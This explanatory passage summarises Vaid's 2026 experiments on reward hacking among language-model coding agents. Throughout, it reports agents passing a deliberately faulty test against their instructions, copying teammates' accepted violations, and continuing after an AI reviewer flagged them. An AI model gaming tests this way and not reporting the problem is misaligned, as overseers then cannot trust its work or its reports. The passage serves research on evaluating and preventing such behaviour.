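Specification gaming can also appear after training, when people give a finished model an objective in its instructions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each a session of a language model that could read files, write programs and run tests. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions asked agents to report any task they could not complete as specified and forbade getting round the tests, so writing a program to pass the faulty test broke the rules.

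When agents worked alone, 7 per cent broke the rules. That rose to 30 of 68 when they also read that a program counted as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents who didn't read that sentence and worked in a team whose shared record was still empty, 4 of 68 broke the rules.

Other agents' work had an even stronger effect. Among agents who saw that a teammate's rule-breaking program had been accepted, 94 per cent broke the rules too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where no program carried a label, 44 per cent of agents with at least one rule-breaking neighbour broke the rules, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

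Violations spread even when a reviewer caught them. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 rule-breaking programs, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those programs still broke the rules. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came before the system had accepted a violation. In one experiment without acceptance labels, 61 of 80 agents broke the rules when they received no warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

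The effect carried over to new problems in some conditions. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents who had seen an accepted violation broke the rules again on a second problem, compared with 32 per cent of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the difference was much smaller (39 compared with 32 per cent). In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second problem.

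Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted violation. Vaid also cites a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied such violations far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which model copies more may depend on the setting. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments he planted the first violation, so the results don't show how often a first violation would occur in ordinary use.

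The same model can follow a rule when tested alone but break it when working in a team, so tests should include the work from other agents that the model will see in use. Vaid also recommends that a system accept a program only after it has passed tests that the agent can't see while it works.
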